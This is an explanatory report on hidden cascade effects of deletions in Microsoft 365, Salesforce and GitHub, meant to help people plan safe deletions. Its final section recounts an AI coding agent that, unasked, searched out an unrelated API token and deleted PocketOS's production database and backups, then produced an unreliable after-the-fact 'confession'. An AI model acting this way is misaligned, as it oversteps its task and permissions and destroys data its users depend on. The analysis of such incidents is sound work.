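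### Losing data by removing a licence

To save money, an administrator may remove a former employee's Microsoft licence but keep the account. *Unlicensed OneDrive Accounts* (Smikar, 2026) calls this the most common shortcut when staff leave, but gives no figures, and Smikar has a commercial interest in the problem because it sells archiving software for Microsoft 365. The shortcut is appealing because the user still appears in the directory and nobody has deleted anything.

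Microsoft deletes the mailbox first, permanently removing it 30 days after the user's Exchange licence is removed. Returning the licence within those 30 days restores the mailbox. In the meantime, eDiscovery, Microsoft's tools for finding evidence, can't search it. The mailbox also won't appear if an agent checks for soft-deleted mailboxes, according to a Microsoft troubleshooting article. The exception is mail on legal hold, which Microsoft keeps for as long as the hold lasts, according to its guidance for schools.

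Customers with at least 5,000 licences can opt in to a further 30 days. With this feature, Microsoft also emails users about 18 days after they lose a licence, but only if they have kept using the mailbox, so a former employee who can no longer sign in would not receive the warning.

Microsoft's documentation is inconsistent about whether removing a user's licence can lead to the removal of their OneDrive. Microsoft's page on OneDrive deletion says that only deleting the account starts the clean-up, and that removing the licence does not. Microsoft's page on unlicensed accounts says that the OneDrive becomes read-only after 60 days and is archived after 93. If the customer hasn't enabled billing and no hold or retention policy applies, Microsoft also begins to remove it on day 93. The second page is more specific and matches the 2026 notice, so an agent should not rely on the first page's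 claim that removing a licence doesn't start the clean-up.

It is also unclear how long investigators can search an archived OneDrive. According to Microsoft's notice, they can search it until it is permanently deleted, but Smikar, summarising Microsoft's later documentation, gives a cut-off of day 275. If Smikar is right, a legal team could lose the ability to search the files three months before Microsoft is allowed to delete them.

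Several other administrative actions can destroy a former employee's data on Microsoft 365 without deleting a user or a file:

- **Closing a legal case.** If an eDiscovery case's hold is keeping an inactive mailbox, Microsoft permanently deletes the mailbox when someone closes the case.
- **Narrowing a retention policy.** Changing a policy from all mailboxes to a list of named people removes its protection from inactive mailboxes.
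- **Removing a hold.** Microsoft's *New cmdlet to remove retention holds from inactive mailboxes* describes a command that lifts several kinds of hold. If no other hold remains, Exchange deletes the mailbox after 30 days.
- **Shortening a retention period.** If a company cuts its policy from five years to three, Microsoft moves archived OneDrives that have passed the new limit to the recycle bin.

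A safeguard that requires human approval only for tools with "delete" in their names would miss all of these, as well as licence removal.

### What the API references mention

Microsoft Graph is Microsoft's API for managing users. Its reference for deleting a user is more informative than Google's three-word description, but both omit consequences that the help pages cover.

| Consequence | Google API reference | Google help page | Microsoft Graph reference | Microsoft mailbox and OneDrive pages |
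|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of the mailbox | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Loss of personal files | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Recovery window | No | 20 days | 30 days | 30 days for mail, about 123 for files |
| Colleagues' access to shared files | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Effect on legal holds | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Groups | No | Groups the user created survive | Memberships return on restore | No |

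Google has a second API call for deleting users, intended for systems that synchronise staff directories. Its reference is just as brief. A successful call returns an empty object, while Microsoft's call for deleting a user returns no content.

An earlier version of the Graph reference, Microsoft's *Delete a user*, said only that "user resources" move to a temporary container for 30 days. The current version names the mailbox and licence assignments. An agent that reads it could reasonably conclude that everything is recoverable for 30 days and nothing is recoverable afterwards. That is roughly right for the account, but OneDrive files and mail on hold can be recoverable for longer.

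An agent that has only Google's reference does not know the deadline for restoring a deleted account. If it assumed that Google's window matched Microsoft's, it would tell its user 25 days after the deletion that there was still time to restore the account, when it had already been unrecoverable for five days.

### Timeline for one departing employee

Dana leaves a company, and an agent deletes her account the same day. Nobody transfers her data, and no hold or retention policy applies to it. All settings are at their defaults, and the directory lists her manager. The last column shows what happens if the agent removes her Microsoft licence but keeps her account.

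| Day | Google Workspace, user deleted | Microsoft 365, user deleted | Microsoft 365, licence removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Dana's mail, files and primary calendar are out of reach; colleagues lose the files she shared; her secondary calendars go | Her account and mailbox are recoverable; her manager gets access to her OneDrive; colleagues can still open shared files | Her mailbox closes and eDiscovery can't search it; her OneDrive still works |
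| 20 | Last day to restore Dana and her data | No change | No change |
| 23 | Her data is gone | Her manager gets a reminder about the OneDrive | No change |
| 30 | No change | Her account and mailbox reach permanent deletion; her OneDrive enters the recycle bin; colleagues lose the shared files | Her mailbox reaches permanent deletion |
| 60 | No change | No change | Her OneDrive becomes read-only |
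| 93 | No change | If anyone restores her OneDrive after this point, it goes into the archive | Her OneDrive goes into the archive, and without billing Microsoft starts to remove it |
| 123 | No change | Her OneDrive reaches permanent deletion | Her OneDrive is still awaiting permanent deletion |

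## Which records does Salesforce delete along with a parent record?

Salesforce, which businesses use to keep track of their clients and sales, lets each business set many of the rules for what is deleted along with a record. Google and Microsoft, by contrast, handle a deleted user's mail and files in mostly the same way for every customer. Deleting one client's record in Salesforce might therefore remove hundreds of other records at one company and none at another. An agent can't tell which will happen from a general description of the product, but it can look up most of a company's rules through the API before it deletes anything.

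### Objects, records and links

Salesforce keeps data in objects, which resemble database tables, and each entry in an object is a record. The standard objects that come with the product include Account, which holds the companies a business deals with (a Salesforce account is not a login), and Contact, which holds the people at those companies. A business can also create custom objects. For example, a firm that maintains lifts might add one for lifts and another for inspections.

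Salesforce's *Relationships Among Standard Objects and Fields* describes two main ways to link a child record to a parent. In a master-detail relationship, Salesforce deletes the child (the detail) when someone deletes the parent (the master). The child also has no separate owner and takes its sharing and security settings from the parent. In a lookup relationship, the child has its own owner and sharing settings, and it usually doesn't need a parent.

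When a parent record is deleted, child records linked to it by a lookup usually survive, but an administrator can choose a different result. An agent that took literally Salesforce's statement that a lookup has "no effect on deletion or security" would wrongly expect every such child to survive.

### What happens to details, and to their details

An agent deletes records through the API by sending a list of up to 200 record IDs. Two Salesforce references, Salesforce's *delete()* and Salesforce's *Factors that Affect Data Access*, explain the rules for what follows:

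1. The caller needs enough access to delete the records on the list, and sometimes needs permission for their parents too.
2. Salesforce also deletes any children whose relationship cascades, which includes all the details of a master.
3. The same rule applies to those children, so the details of a detail go as well.
4. If Salesforce can't delete one of the children, or if something is using it, the deletion of the parent fails.
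5. The reply gives a result for each ID on the list. It doesn't list the children.

For some standard objects, Salesforce deletes related records along with the parent without any customisation. Deleting a case, which is a client's question or complaint, also deletes its comments, history and links to solutions.

Own's *How Cascade Delete Can Put Your Salesforce Data at Risk* warns that after an accidental deletion, administrators may overlook the lost child and grandchild records and struggle to identify what is missing. Own sells backup software, so it has a reason to stress the danger, but the brief reply makes the problem plausible.

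Salesforce says it blocks a caller from deleting an account that has cases, active contracts, contacts with access to the customer portal, or opportunities (potential sales) that are owned by other users or already won by the caller. These checks protect particular standard records, so an account with none of them but thousands of custom detail records may not be protected. An agent could also get past the check on cases by deleting them first, much as it could repeat a rejected Google request with "force" set to true.

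In Salesforce, someone who deletes only a master record can restore both it and its detail records. If they delete a detail record first and then its master, Salesforce permanently removes the detail, so deleting the contents one by one isn't necessarily safer.

A custom object can also have two masters, which makes it a junction object. The lift firm might use one to record which engineers work on which lifts. The user forum thread *What happen if child have two master records and one is deleted?* explains that deleting either master deletes the junction record, and that nobody can restore that record once both masters are gone. Two separate clean-up jobs, each deleting one master, could therefore cause a permanent loss that neither would cause alone.

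Salesforce's *Delete Records Using sObject Relationships* describes a request that deletes a parent record, although its address contains a child object, the child's ID and the name of a relationship. For example, a request that begins with a contact's ID and ends with the contact's link to an account deletes the account. A human reviewer who saw the contact's ID might approve the request, believing it would delete only one person's details.

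### Three settings for a lookup

An administrator who creates a custom lookup field can choose what happens to the child when someone deletes the parent. Salesforce's *CustomField* lists three values for this setting, called deleteConstraint:

| Value | Effect of deleting the parent |
|---|---|
| SetNull (the default) | The child survives, and Salesforce clears the field that linked it to the parent |
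| Restrict | Salesforce rejects the deletion while a child still refers to the parent |
| Cascade | Salesforce deletes the child too |

A cleared field may have been the only record of which client a survey or complaint came from. An agent that reports only deleted records would omit this loss.

A business must ask Salesforce Support to turn on the Cascade option before it appears in the settings of custom lookup fields. *Cascade Delete on Lookup Relationship in Salesforce* gives a template for the request and reports that Salesforce asks a couple of confirmation questions before turning it on. Most businesses have probably never asked for the option, so an agent that assumed lookups don't cascade would usually be right. But it would be wrong at companies that use the option, where deleting a parent record can do the most damage.

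### Code that does not run

Many businesses add their own rules to Salesforce by writing triggers in Apex, Salesforce's programming language. A trigger is code that runs before or after a change to a record, such as a deletion. It might copy an inspection report to an archive before Salesforce deletes the report, or block the deletion if the report is less than ten years old.

Such a trigger gives no protection when the deletion starts with a parent record. Salesforce's *Operations That Don't Invoke Triggers* lists cascading deletions and states that Salesforce checks for triggers only on the records that initiate a deletion. If an agent deletes a lift, the lift's triggers run but those on its inspections don't, so the archive never receives the reports and the ten-year rule has no effect.

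Deleting a lift also deletes all its inspections, even if a trigger blocks the deletion of a single inspection. An agent that tries to delete one inspection as a test and gets an error from the trigger could easily infer, wrongly, that Salesforce would also reject the deletion of the lift.

Triggers on the parent record can widen the effects of a deletion. For example, a trigger on an account could delete invoices that have no cascading link to the account, or send an instruction to another system. A list of the account's child records would not show these effects.

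Triggers also run only for the parent when someone restores it. In the example from Salesforce's *Triggers and Recovered Records*, restoring an account also restores its opportunity, but only the account's "after undelete" trigger runs. If the opportunity's trigger would have added the sale back to a separate finance system, someone has to add it by hand.

### Records that the agent cannot see

An agent that searches for an account's child records before deleting the account can find fewer records than the deletion would remove. This is because, for most API calls, Salesforce returns only the records that the logged-in user is allowed to see.

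Lookups set to Cascade create the largest gap between the records a user can see and the records a deletion removes. SFDC Saga's *How To Enable Cascade Delete On Custom Lookup Relationships Field* (2022) warns that the deletion bypasses security and sharing settings, so users can delete child records they have no access to. Own and *Cascade Delete on Lookup Relationship in Salesforce* give the same warning in similar words. For example, if a legal team links private files on client disputes to accounts through such a lookup, a sales agent could search for an account's files, find none, and then delete them all by deleting the account.

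The gap is narrower for master-detail relationships because detail records inherit their master record's sharing settings. A user who can see a lift can normally see its inspections too. But Salesforce also controls access to whole objects, and an agent without access to the inspection object would find no inspections for any lift.

A count made with the agent's own permissions is therefore a minimum. The agent could instead count through a user with "View All Data", a permission to see all records regardless of sharing settings, and delete through another user with narrower rights. This gives a more complete count but also lets the agent read confidential records it doesn't otherwise need. "Modify All Data" would reveal the same records but also let the agent edit or delete any of them, so it is a poor choice for counting.

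### How long the Recycle Bin keeps records

Salesforce soft-deletes most records, moving them to a Recycle Bin from which a user can restore them for 15 days. Flosum's *Salesforce Recycle Bin Retention*, from another company that sells backups, summarises Salesforce's help pages. Salesforce Support can extend the period to 30 days on request, but records that have been in the bin for more than 15 days are then fully accessible only in Salesforce Classic, the older web interface. Salesforce doesn't guarantee the exact time of permanent deletion.

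Salesforce has published conflicting information about how much the bin can hold. Salesforce's *emptyRecycleBin()* gives a limit of 5,000 records per user licence, so a business with five licences can keep 25,000. When the bin is full, Salesforce removes the oldest records that have been there for at least two hours. According to Flosum, however, Salesforce states in its help pages that there is no limit. An agent planning a large deletion should allow for the limit, which could shorten the recovery window from 15 days to two hours.

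Salesforce's bulk data interfaces offer a "hard delete" that skips the Recycle Bin, so the records can't be restored. The emptyRecycleBin call also permanently removes records, up to 200 at a time. For about a day after that call, a search that includes deleted records may still find them. An agent that finds a record this way might wrongly tell its user that the record is recoverable.

Restoring a parent record normally restores the children that Salesforce deleted with it, according to Salesforce's *undelete()* page. The forum thread on junction objects quotes an explanation that these child records don't appear in the Recycle Bin themselves. So someone looking there for a missing inspection has to know which lift it belonged to and restore the lift's record.

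When it restores a record, Salesforce also reconnects many of the links that the deletion broke. According to Salesforce's *Deleting Records*, these include all custom lookups, but only where nobody has since replaced the link. If a colleague has assigned a survey to a different client since the deletion, the survey stays with that client.

A few kinds of record can't be restored. Salesforce gives the example of AccountTeamMember, which records the colleagues who work on an account, so a restored account might be missing its team. Salesforce tells developers to check whether records can be restored before deleting them.

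The login an agent uses affects who can reverse the deletion. Users need only read access to restore records they deleted themselves, but they need the Modify All Data permission to restore anyone else's. If an agent deletes an account under its own login, the salesperson who asked for the deletion may need an administrator to undo it.

### Reading a company's own rules

Salesforce's documentation explains what each type of link does, but not which links a particular business has created or whether the business chose Restrict or Cascade for a given lookup. Even a language model that had memorised the documentation couldn't determine from it whether deleting an account at the lift firm would delete the account's inspections.

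The describeSObjects call can supply the missing information. It returns a description of an object as it exists in that company's Salesforce, including custom links. Salesforce recommends it to developers who want to be sure what a deletion will remove. According to Salesforce's *DescribeSObjectResult*, the description contains a list called childRelationships, and each entry in the list has these fields, among others:

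| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| childSObject | The name of the child object |
| field | The field on the child that points to the parent |
| relationshipName | The name of the link, usually the plural of the child object's name |
| cascadeDelete | True if Salesforce deletes the child when someone deletes the parent |
| restrictedDelete | True if a child that refers to the parent prevents its deletion |

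The agent can then work out the fan-out:

1. It describes the parent object and reads the two flags for each child relationship.
2. Where restrictedDelete is true, it searches for children of the record. If it finds any, the deletion should fail.
3. Where cascadeDelete is true, it counts the children and notes their IDs.
4. Where both are false, it counts the children that will survive but may lose their link.
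5. It describes each cascading child object in turn and repeats the process until it finds no further children.

A junction record can appear twice, once under each master, so the agent should count distinct IDs. It should also check each object's "undeletable" flag, which means that Salesforce can restore the object's records, not that they are impossible to delete.

Apex code can also read these flags through two methods in Salesforce's *ChildRelationship Class*, isCascadeDelete and isRestrictedDelete. An agent can search for them through the Tooling API, which is meant for building development tools, but the documentation there is misleading. Salesforce's *RelationshipInfo* defines IsCascadeDelete as preventing deletion of the parent until all the child records are gone. This is almost certainly a mistake, because the same entry equates the flag with the Cascade setting, and the references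 for Apex and describeSObjects both define it as deleting the child. An agent that relied on the Tooling API's definition would expect an error but would instead delete the parent and its child records.

The describeSObjects call omits fields that the user doesn't have permission to see, and Salesforce doesn't specify whether a relationship that depends on a hidden field still appears among the child relationships. The flags describe types of record, not individual records, so they provide less information than the previews on some other platforms, and the agent has to count the affected records itself.

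The flags don't cover custom code either. The "triggerable" flag in the description shows only that an object supports triggers, not whether anyone has written one or what it does. To find out, the agent would need permission to read the company's Apex code and would have to interpret it correctly. Researchers have tested language models on similar hidden rules in ServiceNow, another business platform.

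### One account, 241 records

The lift firm has an account for a client called Harbour Hotels, which has closed. The firm tracks 40 of the client's lifts in a custom object, with a master-detail link to the account. Each lift has five inspections, linked to it by another master-detail relationship. The client has returned 12 satisfaction surveys, linked to the account by a lookup with the default setting. For simplicity, the account has no contacts or other children, and nobody has written any triggers.

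| Records | Link | cascadeDelete | Number | Result of deleting the account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harbour Hotels | None | Not applicable | 1 | Deleted |
| Lifts | Master-detail, to the account | True | 40 | Deleted |
| Inspections | Master-detail, to a lift | True | 200 | Deleted |
| Surveys | Lookup, to the account | False | 12 | Kept, but no longer linked to the client |

The deletion removes 1 + 40 + (40 × 5) = 241 records and changes 12 more. The request and the reply each contain one ID.

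An agent that described only the Account object would find the lifts and the surveys but not the inspections, so it would predict 41 deletions and miss the other 200. An agent without access to the inspection object would also predict 41, even if it checked every level.

If the firm had set the lookup field on the 12 surveys to Restrict, Salesforce would reject the request and delete nothing. If it had chosen Cascade, the deletion would remove 253 records.

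If the firm realises within 15 days that Harbour Hotels has only closed for renovation, restoring the account should bring back all 241 records and reconnect the surveys. But if a colleague has linked two of the surveys to another client in the meantime, only the other ten will be reconnected to Harbour Hotels.

An agent working through a list can delete 200 accounts in a single call. If each were like Harbour Hotels, the call would remove 48,200 records. With five licences, the firm's Recycle Bin would hold 25,000 records under the stricter of Salesforce's two published limits. If the child records count towards that limit, Salesforce could start permanently removing records two hours after the call.

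## When does deleting a GitHub repository delete its forks?

Deleting a private GitHub repository deletes its forks, but deleting a public one does not, so an agent needs to know whether a repository is public or private to predict whether its forks will survive. GitHub also normally deletes a person's forks of a private repository when that person loses access to it, even if nobody deletes the repository.

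### How repositories are connected

A repository holds a project's code and its history of saved changes, called commits. It usually also holds issues, where people report bugs or request features, and pull requests, where they propose changes. A fork has its own issues, pull requests, wiki and members, so it may contain weeks of work and discussion that the original doesn't.

GitHub's *Restoring a deleted repository* defines a fork network as a parent repository, its forks, and the forks of those forks. Repositories in a network share code data. According to GitHub's *About permissions and visibility of forks*, people can still reach a deleted fork's commits from any other repository in the network. An agent that deleted a fork to remove a leaked password might report success while the password was still readable through the parent repository.

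Each repository also has a visibility setting. Anyone can see a public repository, only people with access can see a private one, and everyone in the customer's enterprise can see an internal one.

### Visibility decides which forks go

| Deleted repository | What happens to its forks |
|---|---|
| Private | GitHub deletes them |
| Internal | GitHub deletes them |
| Public | They survive, and the oldest active one becomes the new upstream |

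When someone deletes a public repository, one of its forks becomes the new upstream and receives later pull requests, according to GitHub's *What happens to forks when a repository is deleted or changes visibility?*. The owner of that fork may start receiving proposals meant for the original project.

The rule for internal repositories is less settled than the table suggests. GitHub's *Deleting a repository*, in a copy from August 2026, warns that deleting a private or internal repository deletes all its forks. At that time, GitHub described every fork of an internal repository as private. By late November, it described forks that belong to an organisation as internal and only those in personal accounts as private. Its newer summary of how deletion affects forks doesn't mention internal repositories. Because the August warning covers "all forks", an agent should expect deleting an internal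 repository to delete both its internal and private forks.

Whether a repository's forks are deleted with it can depend on its earlier visibility as well as its current visibility. If an owner makes a public repository private and then deletes it, the public forks survive in a separate network. An agent that knew only that the repository was private and had once been forked would wrongly predict that those forks would be deleted.

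Deleting a private repository may also delete forks that the caller has no right to delete directly. An organisation's owners can delete forks of its repositories in personal accounts, but they can only read forks that belong to other organisations. GitHub warns that deleting a private repository deletes all its forks, and it makes no exception for forks in other organisations. Taken literally, the warning means that one company can delete another company's fork by deleting the original. Similarly, an Azure caller with permission to delete a resource group can delete resources in it that they could not delete individually.

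### Losing a fork by losing access

Suppose a company asks an agent to remove a contractor from a private repository when the contract ends. The agent's request names only the repository and the contractor, but GitHub also deletes the contractor's fork. Any work in the fork that nobody had merged into the original may be lost. Copies on the contractor's computer remain, and GitHub makes the customer responsible for ensuring that former collaborators delete confidential material.

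If someone deletes a team or revokes its access to a private repository, GitHub deletes members' forks of that repository unless they also have access through another team. If each of a team's 15 members has forked the same four private repositories, deleting the team could remove 60 forks, although the request names only the team.

However, forks in another organisation survive when an individual loses access to the original, according to GitHub's November text for enterprise customers. For ordinary github.com accounts, GitHub says only that removing access "does not always delete" such forks. Forks also survive if the customer uses LDAP Sync, which copies access rights from a company's staff directory. The person can't open the forks, but regains access if, within three months, they join a team with access to the original.

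GitHub's *REST API endpoints for collaborators* is unusually informative about removing a collaborator, stating that GitHub will delete the person's own fork. Unlike the help page, it doesn't limit this to private repositories, so an agent that read only the reference might expect the removal to delete a contributor's fork of a public project. GitHub may also respond before it finishes updating permissions, so an agent that checks immediately might still see access that is about to be removed.

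GitHub has changed this rule before. When an owner removed a collaborator from a private repository in a personal account, the collaborator used to keep their forks. GitHub announced in *Greater control over forks of your private repositories* that it would delete these forks from then on, as it already did for organisations. A language model that learned the older rule would predict that the fork survives.

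According to GitHub's *Reinstating a former member of your organization*, an owner who takes back a former member within three months can restore that person's private forks of the organisation's repositories by choosing "Add and reinstate" rather than "Add and start fresh". The procedure is for people who left the whole organisation, so it may not help someone who lost access to only one repository.

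### Why a public repository can be harder to restore

Some deleted GitHub repositories can be restored within 90 days. People can restore repositories that belonged to their personal accounts, but only an organisation's owners can restore its repositories. Because anyone with admin rights over a repository may be able to delete it, an agent with those rights might need an owner's help to undo a mistaken deletion.

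A deleted repository may take up to an hour to become available for restoration. An agent that checks sooner could wrongly conclude that the deletion is permanent. Restoring the repository doesn't restore team permissions, so someone has to grant them again.

The fork network is the larger obstacle, because an owner can't restore a repository from the settings page until every other repository in its network has been deleted or has left the network. The owner can ask GitHub Support instead, but on github.com only customers on paid plans have this option, according to GitHub's *恢复已删除的仓库*, the Chinese edition of the restoration page.

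GitHub doesn't say so directly, but it follows that deleting a public repository removes less than deleting a private one and can be harder to undo. If an agent deletes a volunteer's free tool that has 300 public forks, GitHub removes only the original repository. The volunteer then can't restore it while those forks exist, and can't delete other people's forks. Without a paid plan, Support won't restore it either. Most of the code probably survives in the forks, but the original's issues and pull requests don't.

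Deleting a private repository normally leaves its network empty. The owner should then be able to restore the original without help from Support.

Private forks deleted with the original may not be recoverable. A 2025 version of GitHub's *About forks* states that a deleted fork can't be restored on github.com. That can't be true in every case, because reinstating a former member can bring forks back, and the restoration page has no such rule. But even if the ordinary restoration rules apply to forks, restoring one repository makes the fork network non-empty. Read literally, the rules would then block self-service restoration of the others. An agent should assume that restoring the original won't bring back its forks.

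### A private repository with 12 forks

A theatre company keeps the code for its ticket shop in a private repository. Twelve developers have private forks of it, and none of those forks has forks of its own. The company has switched to another ticket system and asks an agent to delete the old repository. The agent requests the deletion of only that repository, but GitHub also deletes the 12 forks. The company can probably restore the original afterwards, but it may have lost anything that existed only in the forks.

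An agent that knew the rules for public repositories might try to save the 12 forks by making the original public before deleting it. This works because each fork becomes a separate private repository with its own network, so deleting the original removes only that repository.

Making the repository public exposes every commit in it, including commits that developers had pushed to their private forks. If a developer saved a database password in a fork, anyone on the internet might be able to read it. An agent that checked only the original repository's files beforehand could easily miss the password.

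Making a private repository public before deleting it is not a safe workaround, although an agent that measured success by the number of surviving repositories would prefer it. Even if the company deleted the repository a minute later, someone could already have copied the code. If they had forked it, their public fork would survive the deletion and become the new upstream, and the company could not restore the original without GitHub's help. Making the repository private again would also leave the fork public.

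Another possibility is to disconnect the forks beforehand. GitHub's *Detaching a fork* describes a "Leave fork network" button, but it works only for public forks that are smaller than 1 GB and have no forks of their own. For a private fork, someone with admin access has to rebuild it by hand:

1. Make a full copy of the fork's code and history on a computer.
2. Delete the fork on GitHub.
3. Create a new repository with the same name in the same place.
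4. Upload the copy to the new repository.

The new repository keeps the commits but loses the fork's issues, pull requests, wiki and comments. Between the second and fourth steps, the copy on the computer may be the only complete one the developer controls. An agent that runs all four steps in one script should check that copy before deleting anything.

| What the agent does | Repositories removed | What remains | Main cost |
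|---|---|---|---|
| Deletes the private original | 13 | Nothing on GitHub | The forks may be unrecoverable |
| Makes the original public, then deletes it | 1 | 12 private forks | Every commit becomes public, including those from the forks |
| Rebuilds all 12 forks, then deletes the original | 13 | 12 new private repositories | The forks' issues, pull requests and wikis are lost |

If the company only wants to retire the repository, the agent could archive it instead of deleting it. GitHub's API call for updating a repository has a field that archives it, and setting that field to false later unarchives it.

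### What the API reference leaves out

GitHub's API reference for deleting a repository mostly covers who may make the call. The caller needs admin access, and an organisation can block members from deleting its repositories. The request contains the owner and repository names, and a successful call returns only a status code. The entry does not cover forks, team permissions or the 90-day restoration period.

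The help page on deletion covers all of these, but the API reference for deleting a repository doesn't mention forks. An agent that had read only the API reference could therefore know how to delete the theatre's repository without knowing that this would also delete 12 others. If it compared that entry with the one for removing a collaborator, which does mention forks, it might reasonably but wrongly conclude that deleting a repository doesn't affect them.

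Similarly, GitHub's reference for changing a repository's visibility describes a field that takes "public", "private" or "internal", but doesn't mention that making a private repository public exposes commits from its forks. That warning is on the help page about forks.

To delete a repository on GitHub's website, a person has to read warnings, click a button to confirm that they understand the effects, and type the repository's name. The manual page for GitHub's command-line equivalent, *gh repo delete*, lists a "--yes" option that skips the confirmation prompt, and the page contains no warning about forks.

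An agent's permission may also be broader than its task. GitHub's older access tokens, which programs use in place of a password, need a specific permission called delete_repo to delete repositories. Its newer "fine-grained" tokens use the same "Administration" permission for deleting a repository as for editing its topics, the labels that describe its subject. If someone with admin access creates such a token so that an agent can edit topics, the agent can also delete the repository, unless the organisation has blocked deletion.

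### Why a shorter warning may not mean a smaller loss

GitHub's warning about what a deletion permanently removes has become shorter over time. An early edition of *Deleting a repository* listed the repository, wiki, issues and comments. The edition for version 3.9 of GitHub Enterprise Server, which customers run on their own machines, instead listed team permissions and release attachments, which are files that developers publish with a particular version of their software, such as an installer. The edition for version 3.17 listed only team permissions, and the August 2026 help page has the same warning.

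An agent comparing the two later versions can't tell from the shorter text whether restoring a repository now brings back its release attachments. GitHub may have changed how it handles them, or it may only have edited the warning. GitHub's announcement about collaborators' forks is much better evidence of a change, because it describes both the old behaviour and the new one.

The warning about private forks has changed less, and all these editions state that deleting a private repository deletes its forks. Before deleting a repository with published releases, an agent should download the attached files. A developer can often rebuild an installer from the code, but not always with the same tools, and a missing file could break the download links customers use.

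## Why can an agent that reads the documentation still be wrong?

In April 2026 an AI coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes car rental software, and its backups with a single API call. Railway, the cloud platform that stored the data, had documented that deleting storage also deletes its backups. But this warning was on a different page from the API call's documentation, and Railway's description of its 48-hour undo period made deletion sound safer than it was. An agent could have read much of this documentation and still been wrong about what the call would do.

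### The PocketOS deletion

A database on Railway sits on a volume, a piece of disk storage that also holds its own scheduled backups, so both the database and the backups depend on the volume. Customers can divide a project into environments, such as production, which serves real users, and staging, where developers test changes.

The fullest account comes from the company's founder, Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, posted the day after the deletion. PocketOS was using Cursor, a coding tool, with Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. Crane describes these events:

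1. The agent was doing a routine task in staging when it ran into a credential mismatch.
2. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a Railway volume, which nobody had asked it to do.
3. It searched for an API token and found one in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains.
4. It sent Railway a volumeDelete request containing one volume's ID.
5. Railway deleted the volume, which held the production database, and the backups went with it. This took nine seconds.

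Crane writes that the deletion happened on a Friday, the day after 23 April, so the date was 24 April 2026. Some outlets got the date wrong. *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026), a news report republished by the AI Incident Database, gives the date as "Friday, April 25", but the 25th was a Saturday.

The newest backup PocketOS could use was three months old. On Saturday morning people arrived to collect rental cars, and the rental firms had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Firms that had joined PocketOS in the previous three months had no accounts in the restored database, although the payment processor was still billing them.

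More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell Crane whether it could recover the data. On 27 April, Crane announced that Railway had recovered it, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026). Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that the recovery took two days, while TechRadar's *'It took 9 seconds'* reports that Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, helped restore the data within an hour. The hour may be measured only from when Cooper stepped in.

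### What Railway had documented

Railway's documentation described the cascade correctly, but its dashboard was misleading about how the API would behave. The loss was also less permanent than it looked.

The warning about the cascade is near the end of Railway's *Backups*, in a list of caveats: "Wiping a volume deletes all backups." It comes between a note that displayed backup sizes may be slightly out of date and one about where customers can restore backups. Even a reader who found it might have wondered whether "wiping" meant deleting a volume or only emptying it.

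Railway's *Manage Volumes with the Public API* warns that the volume deletion call will "permanently delete the volume and all its data", but doesn't mention that the call also deletes the backups. The same page has a command to "lock" a backup. An agent might take this as protection against deletion, but Railway describes the lock only as preventing the backup from expiring.

Customers had 48 hours to undo a volume deletion made in Railway's dashboard, but a volume deletion made through the API was immediate. Before the incident, Railway employee Abdelwahab had promised a 48-hour grace period for deletions "on Railway" in *How We Oops-Proofed Infrastructure Deletion on Railway*, without mentioning an exception for the API. The code samples in his post do show that Railway's software deletes immediately when a setting called delayDeletion is off. A careful agent could have noticed this route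 to immediate deletion, but not that the public API used it.

On 13 April, 11 days before the PocketOS deletion, another Railway customer reported deleting the wrong one of two volumes with the volumeDelete call (antjanlaban, 2026, *Postgress volume lost*). A Railway employee replied that the deletion was immediate and permanent, and that the 48-hour window in Railway's volume documentation applied only to deletions made in the dashboard. So at least one person at Railway knew about the difference before PocketOS lost its database.

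Railway also held copies of customers' data that the customers could not see. Abdelwahab writes in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that Railway keeps offsite "disaster backups" for events such as hardware failure, even for customers who haven't set up any backups. He doesn't say which copy Railway used to restore PocketOS's data, but Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026), in *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*, attribute the recovery to the provider's own backups.

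Railway's backup page doesn't mention these offsite copies. Neither did the employee who answered antjanlaban, who had asked for any snapshot or backup from Railway's infrastructure. An agent that had read the whole page would have predicted permanent loss. That would have been the right assumption to act on, because Railway had not promised customers that it could recover a deleted volume from these copies.

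### Railway's changes and the dispute over blame

Railway changed the API within days, so volumeDelete now also allows 48 hours to undo a deletion. According to Abdelwahab, Railway also delays deleting the backups and plans to make clearer how much access each kind of token gives. In *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, a reply to a question about the incident from a customer, sungkhum, confirmed that the API call now has the same grace period as the dashboard.

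Railway also encourages customers to connect agents through its MCP server, which uses short-lived tokens and a fixed set of tools. Abdelwahab writes that this makes it impossible for an agent to "go rogue". That claim is too strong if any of the tools can delete resources, because an agent could still delete the wrong one.

Crane blames both vendors, and Railway more than Cursor. Cursor had advertised guardrails against destructive actions, and PocketOS had added its own safety rules, but neither stopped the agent. He complains that Railway's API required no confirmation, that the backups were in the same volume as the data, and that a token created for managing domains could delete a database.

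Abdelwahab concedes that Railway's process for creating tokens made it easy to choose more access than a task needed. But he says the agent decided to delete the volume, and he describes volumeDelete as a "legacy endpoint" that let the agent skip Railway's protections. That description is hard to reconcile with Railway's documentation, which presented the call as the way to delete a volume through the public API.

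The two also disagree about whether a safer token was available. Crane writes that customers could not limit a token to one environment or one kind of operation. Abdelwahab writes that they could limit a token to a single project, or to one environment within it. He mentions finer permissions only for third-party apps that act on a user's behalf. If PocketOS needed the token to manage production domains, limiting it to production might not have prevented it from deleting production volumes.

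Cursor and Anthropic had made no public statement when Tom's Hardware reported the recovery. Computing reports that many people on X thought PocketOS was at least as much to blame because it had trusted an agent with critical work.

### The agent's written explanation

Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume. In what Crane calls a confession, the agent replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, had not checked whether environments shared the volume's ID, and had not read Railway's documentation.

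The reply isn't evidence of why the agent made the call. A language model generated it when asked to account for a disaster, and could have produced the same list of failings whatever had led to the deletion. Parts of the reply also don't fit the facts. The agent quoted a rule against destructive commands in git, a tool for tracking changes to code, and then declared that it had violated every principle it was given, but deleting a Railway volume is not a git command.

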